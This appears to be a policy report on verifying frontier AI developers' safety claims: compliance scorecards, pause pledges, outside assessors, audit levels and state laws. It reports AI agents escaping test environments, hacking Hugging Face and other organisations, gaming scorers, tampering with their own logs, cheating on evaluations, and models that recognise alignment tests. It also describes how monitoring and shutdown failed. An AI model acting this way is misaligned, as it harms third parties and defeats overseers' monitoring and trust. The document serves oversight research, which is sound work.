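The record is mixed. Frontier AI developers have published damaging facts about themselves, sometimes when no law required it. They have also weakened important promises, and their tests and monitoring have missed serious incidents. None of the disputes described here has led to a public finding that a developer knowingly lied, but outsiders rarely had enough information to tell.

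### How reviewers have scored the developers

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary safety commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed up in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every company using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

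A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised. A zero means the researchers found no such evidence, though the company may have kept its promise without saying so. This is most likely for security, where companies have good reason to keep quiet. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average score was 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but the company scores it lists average 17%.) Some companies could probably disclose more without helping attackers, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points.

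The scores can also be too generous. A false statement in a company's documents would have earned the same point as a true one, and companies easily earned points for vague promises. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children", and Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, many of them only because they made no models that generate either. Wang and colleagues question whether such general commitments mean anything. Almost any step counts as keeping a promise to work on "advancing privacy", so nobody can show that a company has broken it.

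All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. OpenAI, the top scorer, did not earn the point for reporting its models' limitations.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on their safety practices. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas using 37 indicators, which they weighted as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows the results alongside those of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the White House study. On the index's scale, 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

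| Company | White House commitments, evidence to end of 2024 | Safety index, summer 2025 | Safety index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | 77% | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| xAI | Did not sign | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | 0.37 | 0.47 |

OpenAI scored 83% in one study and roughly a C in another because the first measured whether it had published evidence of its efforts and the second measured whether those efforts were good enough. The small rises between 2025 and 2026 mean little, since the institute changed some of its indicators and reviewers. xAI's grade changed more, but its fall may be partly due to the company not returning the survey in 2026, for the first time. The grades also depend on the reviewers, who included campaigners for stronger regulation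 such as Sneha Revanur, head of the advocacy group Encode.

The reviewers found some companies' reporting thin. One wrote that xAI's risk assessments had "gaping holes", such as a lack of data on whether its models could carry out AI research. Google DeepMind's model reports were less detailed than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, had not published a safety framework.

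The Future of Life Institute says it could not verify individual claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful. A developer could therefore have raised its grade by exaggerating skilfully, just as it could have raised its score in the White House study. The institute did not try to grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they disclose too little.

### Promises to pause

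The 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the erosion of a voluntary system before governments have built a durable replacement.

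The argument for the new condition is that a developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. That may be right, but the companies already had competitors when they made the original pledges. The reviewers called the change a "moving goalpost". A pledge is of little use to outsiders if the company can rewrite it as its models approach the danger threshold, even if it announces the change, as Anthropic did with its 2024 and 2025 amendments.

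Companies have sometimes behaved better than their weakened pledges required. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, and in September it stopped training its most capable models again, both times without waiting for its competitors. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It kept its promise even though it lost the contract, which is better evidence of good faith than a promise that has never been tested.

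Anthropic's limits on military use are still hard to check. According to the Future of Life Institute, reporters asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's model, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. He may be reading the company's rule correctly, but Anthropic can't verify that a customer followed it without knowing what the customer did.

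### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that its own safety framework required. The allegation mattered legally because California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and forbids misleading statements about their compliance.

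The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The framework calls for extra safeguards on models with that rating, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

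OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the system card it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous.

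Even on OpenAI's reading, the release complied only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI judged that it did, based on indirect tests and the opinion of its own experts, but has said that it has no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks on its own. This casts some doubt on OpenAI's judgement but doesn't prove it wrong, because a model can lead such a ranking and still fall below whatever level of autonomy OpenAI considers dangerous.

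The dispute resembles the one between the strict and lenient assessors of the machining company, except that OpenAI wrote its own standard, interpreted it, chose the tests and judged the results. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a developer choose its own plan and change it when necessary.

California's attorney general can seek penalties that may reach millions of dollars. In February, the office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

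### Incidents that tests and monitoring missed

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a new model had revealed kinds of failure that its existing pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI had paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests. The admission was useful, but it also means that a good test result in a system card may be weak evidence about a model that can work for much longer than the tests last.

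The same day, OpenAI found evidence of something much worse. It had been testing two models, an unreleased prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of difficult hacking problems called ExploitGym. Copies of the models, working as independent agents, had escaped from the test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the sequence:

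| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 | The attack peaks |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

OpenAI later admitted that, with hindsight, early signals could have prompted a faster response. It also said that the agents' behaviour was unintended, and that models under internal evaluation did not have the same safeguards as its public products.

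OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' attack on Hugging Face was incomplete. In July it reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. The two organisations found that the agents could already produce an answer to any problem in the test. The agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as honestly obtained. The agents had also tampered with the logs of their own actions.

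The attack was also much larger than earlier accounts had assumed, with about 700 agents taking part rather than one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had published its first account within about a day of discovering its role, so the errors more likely reflect haste than deceit. But the correction matters for safety because an agent stealing answers calls for a more secure test, whereas hundreds of agents co-operating to hide their cheating cast doubt on other test results too.

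OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only July 7 to 13, although the activity that led to the attack had begun in May. They could therefore check the account of the attack, but not how OpenAI had handled earlier warnings or why it took a week to notice. For those questions, the public depends on OpenAI's 37-page report, which omits the instructions its researchers gave the agents. Brundage and colleagues had warned in January that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

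On August 3, Iowa's attorney general, on behalf of 15 states, accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight and transparency" (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's report, published three weeks later, weakens the transparency charge but supports much of the oversight charge. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, adds that state attorneys general had secured commitments from the company about this kind of safety decision.

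In its August report, OpenAI described "faster mechanisms to detect and stop" dangerous activity and work to keep models under test off the internet. On September 20, less than four weeks later, another research model found a gap in the system that filters internet addresses, reached the internet, and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's own incident report. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

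OpenAI had clearly become faster at detection since July, when it had needed about a week, but its means of stopping a model had not improved as much. In August, OpenAI had described some of its improvements as unfinished, so the September escape did not make its report false, but a reader would reasonably have expected the shutdown to work.

In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* claimed that a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is more exact than "faster", so an assessor could check it by ordering a halt without warning and timing it.

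### How much bad news do developers volunteer?

Most of the public details of the September escape come from OpenAI, including the embarrassing one about the shutdown. The model had reached only a chatbot, so the incident might never have become public without OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI also suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It did not resume training the model that escaped, and planned to train a replacement from scratch.

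This was one of several such disclosures. Four days before the escape, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI had revealed six other incidents and was introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that a model had published a researcher's password-like access token while trying to cheat on a mathematical task.

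Anthropic made its main disclosure after OpenAI's July announcement prompted it to search its own records. It learned that a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access, and that Anthropic's models had used the connection to hack three other companies, stealing data from one and planting malware at another. The hacks had happened months earlier, and nobody had noticed them at the time.

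Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. They support a bill in Congress that would create licensed independent verification organisations, so they have a stake in the argument. Their claim is probably right about Anthropic's incidents. It is overstated for OpenAI's attack, because Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew it was responsible, and investigators might have traced it anyway. Still, OpenAI named itself within a day of finding the evidence. It did so even though California's disclosure rules did not cover the attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

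Voluntary disclosures are good evidence that the disclosed events happened, since a company gains little by inventing its own failures. They are weaker evidence that nothing else happened, because a developer that published nine incidents and hid a tenth would look as candid as one that had published everything.

Outsiders have sometimes learned of incidents late or found them first. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics, but the Australian authorities did not hear about it until September. OpenAI may have discovered the breach late or been slow to report it. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records. In September the research organisation Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had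 not confirmed this by the end of the month, and the department found no sign that the attempt had worked. METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across the major developers.

These cases can't show how often reporting is honest, for much the same reason that False Claims Act cases can't. A false statement that nobody detects isn't counted. Developers that search hardest for incidents also look worse. Anthropic's three break-ins would still be unknown if it had not searched its old records, and a competitor that never searched would have a cleaner record. A developer that has reported no incidents may have better controls or worse monitoring.

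### Can employees contradict the official account?

Insiders exposed five of the six false security claims by defence contractors and universities described earlier, so it matters a great deal whether AI developers' employees are free to speak. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story.

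The three researchers disputed OpenAI's reasons for dismissing them in a letter to its safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but gave no further details. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not say publicly what the researchers had shared.

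Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. A company that lets evaluators see its most sensitive systems needs rules about what employees may pass on, and a safety researcher can break those rules with good intentions. But OpenAI's explanation is too general to check, and it leaves other employees unsure which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired. The researchers fear that the company's communications about the dismissals have already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

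The three were able to publish their account, which is evidence that OpenAI cannot completely silence its critics. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but says Meta has undermined it by enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism of the company.

METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack in August, more than a month before OpenAI announced the dismissals. The dismissals pose a greater risk to the next investigation, because the records a developer hands over are harder to interpret when its employees don't feel free to explain them.

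## What do outside assessors of AI developers check today?

Outside assessors mostly test an AI model's capabilities shortly before its release. Since August 2026, a few have also worked inside Anthropic and then OpenAI, where they can study how each company uses its own models. Published assessments rarely cover how well a developer protects its model weights or whether its managers followed their own release rules, and no assessor can yet rule out deliberate deception.

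### How assessors test a model

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer, according to Brundage and colleagues. A few organisations get early access to models. METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete on their own, Apollo Research checks whether models deceive people or hide their abilities, and SecureBio tests them on virology.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that it gave both bodies early versions of its o3 model in 2025. The US center tested the model's abilities in hacking and biology, and the UK institute's tests included hacking and chemistry. Brundage and colleagues report that the two bodies have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

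OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the terms for private testers, who sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI offers all of them payment, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. The company says payment never depends on the result. Testers need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. The sample contract makes its own terms confidential, along with anything a tester discovers by using an unreleased model. A tester who found a dangerous ability before release would therefore need OpenAI's permission to warn the public.

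Sometimes assessors check a developer's method instead of testing the model themselves. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested whether a criminal could retrain it to be dangerous. OpenAI ran the test itself, because few outsiders have the necessary infrastructure, and asked outside assessors to criticise the design and results. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists a contribution to this review.

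### A test with three answers

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave METR online access to the final model, to a version without guardrails and to the model's raw reasoning, along with a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. METR then gave the model software tasks and estimated its "time horizon", which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

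The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
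| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI, the company under assessment, had supplied.

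METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving and that OpenAI had shared the incidents. It took this as a sign that OpenAI would catch worse behaviour too. Twelve days after the date of METR's report, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's monitoring was slow to catch it. METR had warned that tests before release can't show whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring, because finding that out takes deep access to internal systems.

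OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. METR says it understood the review to be about confidentiality and changed no conclusions as a result. But it pointed out that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic had said publicly in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace.

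METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mainly to analyse the data. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described METR's access as "employee-like". By then, six METR employees had Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

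METR estimated the speed of progress using an index that Anthropic builds from many tests. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean that the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do.

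METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts what METR found. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

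Anthropic's public statement was defensible because its best estimate was below two, but the statement left out how close to two the estimate was. An assessor can catch this kind of omission only by reading both the published and unpublished versions, not by testing the model.

The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell how much of the result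 they are taking on trust, which is an improvement on the terms of the June test at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised outside evaluators the same level of access as employees. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The rules provide for a secure workplace at OpenAI, a way to settle disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and waiting periods before people move between OpenAI and the assessors.

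The assignments are narrow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. They will study training, testing and internal use, and check whether a model's written reasoning would reveal such an attempt. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site assessment of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

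NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the pledge, but credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to find out if OpenAI refuses to show Apollo something important.

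The case for placing assessors inside a company is strong, although the organisations making it also hope to do the work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. METR's June test supports this. METR had the final version of one of the models involved and noticed its cheating, but could not see what other copies were doing inside OpenAI.

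### Testing a model and auditing a company

Assessors check different things in a model test than in a company audit, even when the same people do both. The table shows how each applies to five claims a developer might publish.

| Claim | What testing the model can show | What auditing the company can add |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't help anyone make a biological weapon | That it can, if testers draw the ability out. Failing to do so is weaker evidence that it can't | Whether the developer ran the tests it reported and left out bad results |
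| Our safeguards stop misuse | Whether skilled attackers can get past them | Whether the same safeguards run on every version and for every customer |
| Our model weights are protected | Almost nothing | Who can reach the weights, and whether a hired attacker can |
| We monitor how our staff and systems use models | Almost nothing | Whether the monitoring covers every system and how fast people respond to alerts |
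| We followed our own rules before release | Almost nothing | What managers knew, and when they decided |

Assessors cover dangerous abilities best. They also test safeguards. For example, the UK AI Security Institute found one attack method that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden hacking material for every malicious request in a set supplied by OpenAI. Assessors only began to study internal use of models closely in 2026. METR's work at Anthropic and the pilots by Apollo and Transluce do not aim to test the security of model weights. Even if all of these assessments went well, they would not settle the December dispute over whether OpenAI and Anthropic reach RAND's security level 3.

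Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a correct finding about one part of a company that misleads people about the whole. An auditor might examine a well-behaved public product while a riskier version runs internally. Something like this happened at OpenAI, where models under internal evaluation lacked some of the safeguards on its public products. A company might also guard its public service well but leave its research systems exposed, and thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers. Parts that seem safe separately can also be unsafe together, for instance when a model refuses a harmful request in conversation but carries out the same task in harmless-looking steps.

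### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as verifying a developer's claims and judging its practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. In January 2026 they did not think auditing in this full sense existed yet. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much auditors accept without verification.

| Level | Duration | Evidence and access | What it could still miss |
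|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Online access to several versions of one system, with and without filters; its reasoning; some internal documents; interviews with key staff; the company's written statements | Abilities that only sophisticated methods draw out, gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of several systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; interviews across departments | Problems in anything the auditors didn't sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
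| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision, continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware suppliers |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the computer chips themselves, several independent teams, surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied encryption |

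At the developer whose engineer did not know that a research team had copied the model weights to a second cluster, an AAL-1 auditor would probably read the access policy, accept the engineer's answer and miss the copy. An AAL-2 auditor would test the access controls directly, but only on the systems in the sample. AAL-3 auditors would have a full account of the company's computing power and could ask what the second cluster was for. An AAL-4 audit should expose the copy even if managers had falsified the records to hide it.

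Auditors at AAL-2 assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so a good result at that level does not rule out fraud. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 with arms control in mind, and they think it might one day be needed to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, the paper expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. It said AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment, and that both dates were very uncertain. It counted METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's later work at Anthropic had roughly the length and the kind of access that AAL-2 requires,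 but it was limited to one question about the company and did not cover most of the company's safety practices.

Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain from more auditing. Still, the levels make it harder for anyone, including those organisations, to oversell an audit. When a developer announces an AAL-1 audit, readers can tell that the auditors accepted much of what it told them without verifying it.

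### How a compliance review could work

A compliance review checks a developer against its own safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* breaks the design into six choices: who does the review, what evidence they may use, how they judge compliance, what they disclose to outsiders, how the findings affect decisions, and when the review takes place. For each choice, it proposes a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. It warns that a review costs money and can damage a developer's reputation, but suggests that practices from other industries would reduce these problems.

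What a reviewer could see and how it reported its findings would have mattered in the dispute over whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. A reviewer limited to public documents would have been in the same position as the Midas Project, the watchdog that made the complaint. With access to internal messages, a reviewer could have found out how OpenAI's staff had interpreted the disputed clause before anyone complained. A verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant" would have forced the reviewer to choose one reading. In a longer finding, the reviewer could have explained that the answer depended on whether the model could work alone for long periods, and how weak the evidence on that was.

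Timing would probably have mattered most, because OpenAI could still have added the safeguards or clarified the wording before the release. A yearly review might have reached the same finding months after customers started using the model.

### What developers want from assessors

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, says outside assessors can confirm a developer's own work, test the model by different methods, or supply skills and staff that the developer lacks. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says outside assessments complement internal ones rather than replace them. It also lets developers decide when to involve assessors and how deeply, which preserves the conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's audits.

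The forum explains why a developer's test is hard to repeat. The assessor needs a nearly identical version of the model, the exact wording of each prompt and the same scoring rules, and some of these may be trade secrets. Even then, the same model can give different answers on different runs. But repeating a test can expose problems that reading a description of it would not, such as mistakes in how the developer ran it or a result that changes when someone rewords the question slightly.

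Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model instructions and tools, keeps track of earlier steps and lets the model retry after a failure. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that the same model may finish a long task in one harness but never in another. In long hacking exercises, for example, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed the record of earlier work so the model did not lose track.

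Results also depend on how much text a model is allowed to process. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit in its hacking exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. A report that a model "cannot" break into a network may therefore mean only that it could not do so with the tools and token limit it was given. A determined attacker might have better tools and more money.

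OpenAI recommends matching the harness to the claim. To find the most a model can do, testers should use the strongest realistic harness. To compare two models, they should keep the conditions the same. To test safeguards, they should give the attack the resources a real attacker would have. If performance is still rising when the budget runs out, they should report the score as a lower limit.

The advice is sound and would have prevented some misleading results. But evaluators can also overestimate what a model can do. METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours for GPT-5.4, then cut it to about 6 after human reviewers removed successes that came from cheating. Outsiders who lack the developer's knowledge of how to get the best from its model tend to understate what it can do, so they depend on the developer for help. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on this and asks them to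 run at least one baseline in Codex, its coding tool.

### No agreed list of requirements

Pentagon assessors have 110 requirements to check, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in August 2025 that no technical standards existed for testing frontier models' abilities. The lack of standards makes results from different assessors hard to compare. In July 2026 an international network of government AI institutes published guidance for outside evaluators, based on earlier American guidance, on how to choose tests and draw out a model's abilities (NAAIMES, 2026). The guidance should make tests more consistent, but it doesn't specify which protections a developer must have.

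Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body that would set standards for auditors, with government approval, and discipline bad auditors. A common list of requirements would show outsiders which requirement assessors disagreed about, though it would not end disagreement, since competent assessors can differ even over the Pentagon's list.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if high scores might lead OpenAI to remove its abilities or block its release. The model answered almost every question correctly, but in 52% of these cases its written reasoning showed moderate or strong signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the comparison cases. The good result is therefore weaker evidence of how the model would behave when it thinks nobody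 is checking.

One remedy is to let assessors read the model's reasoning, as OpenAI has let METR and Apollo do since GPT-5. This works only if the reasoning accurately reflects the model's intentions, so METR also wants developers to avoid training models based on what their reasoning contains, which could teach them to hide those intentions. Another remedy is to study models doing real work inside the company, as Apollo plans to do.

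Neither remedy is complete. METR warned in June that it might worry more about future models if they showed far fewer visible faults, because the models might have learned to evade detection. The problem is growing as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concluded in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

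### Systems that change within weeks

Most assessments of AI developers so far have covered a single point in time, and developers often update their systems without inviting the assessors back. Brundage and colleagues think an audit of an AI developer can become misleading within days or weeks, because the developer may give the model a new tool, loosen a filter or replace the model. By comparison, a defence contractor's CMMC cybersecurity certificate lasts three years.

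One proposal is to check each part of a company about as often as it changes. Auditors would review management and safety culture once or twice a year, and examine training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen. Automated monitoring would cover settings that change daily. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them no longer held. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors would also use statistical signatures to confirm that customers were using the model they had examined. The Cyber AB has suggested something similar for contractors, but an AI developer would need it far more.

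### The security risk of access

Assessors looking for a model's worst behaviour often test versions with weaker safeguards, so each additional tester adds risk. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of a hacking test. Giving assessors access to weights or security plans would be riskier still, since a leak could help someone steal the model.

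Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices, and that sensitive material be divided among them so that no one sees everything. They also want to protect the auditor's tests from the developer, which could otherwise train its models to pass them. Software that hides each side's secrets from the other could protect both the developer's material and the auditor's tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried one such system by January 2026, but only on small models not in commercial use. For now, assessors who want deep access mostly have to work in the developer's offices, under its security rules and often on its computers.

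## What do laws and bills require AI developers to have verified?

Most laws on frontier AI require developers to publish safety frameworks and forbid misleading statements, but don't require outside checks. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would also require licensed assessors to judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough. Congress had not passed it by the start of December 2026.

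### The laws already passed

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors, and each report must state how far they were involved. A developer that seldom uses outside assessors could apparently comply by saying so.

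New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and closely follows California's SB 53, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. An early version of the RAISE Act required a yearly independent audit, and a draft of SB 53 would have required one from 2030, but both states dropped the requirement.

Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026. ML Strategies, a lobbying firm, describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier AI. Apart from audits, the three laws have much in common. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their shared themes.

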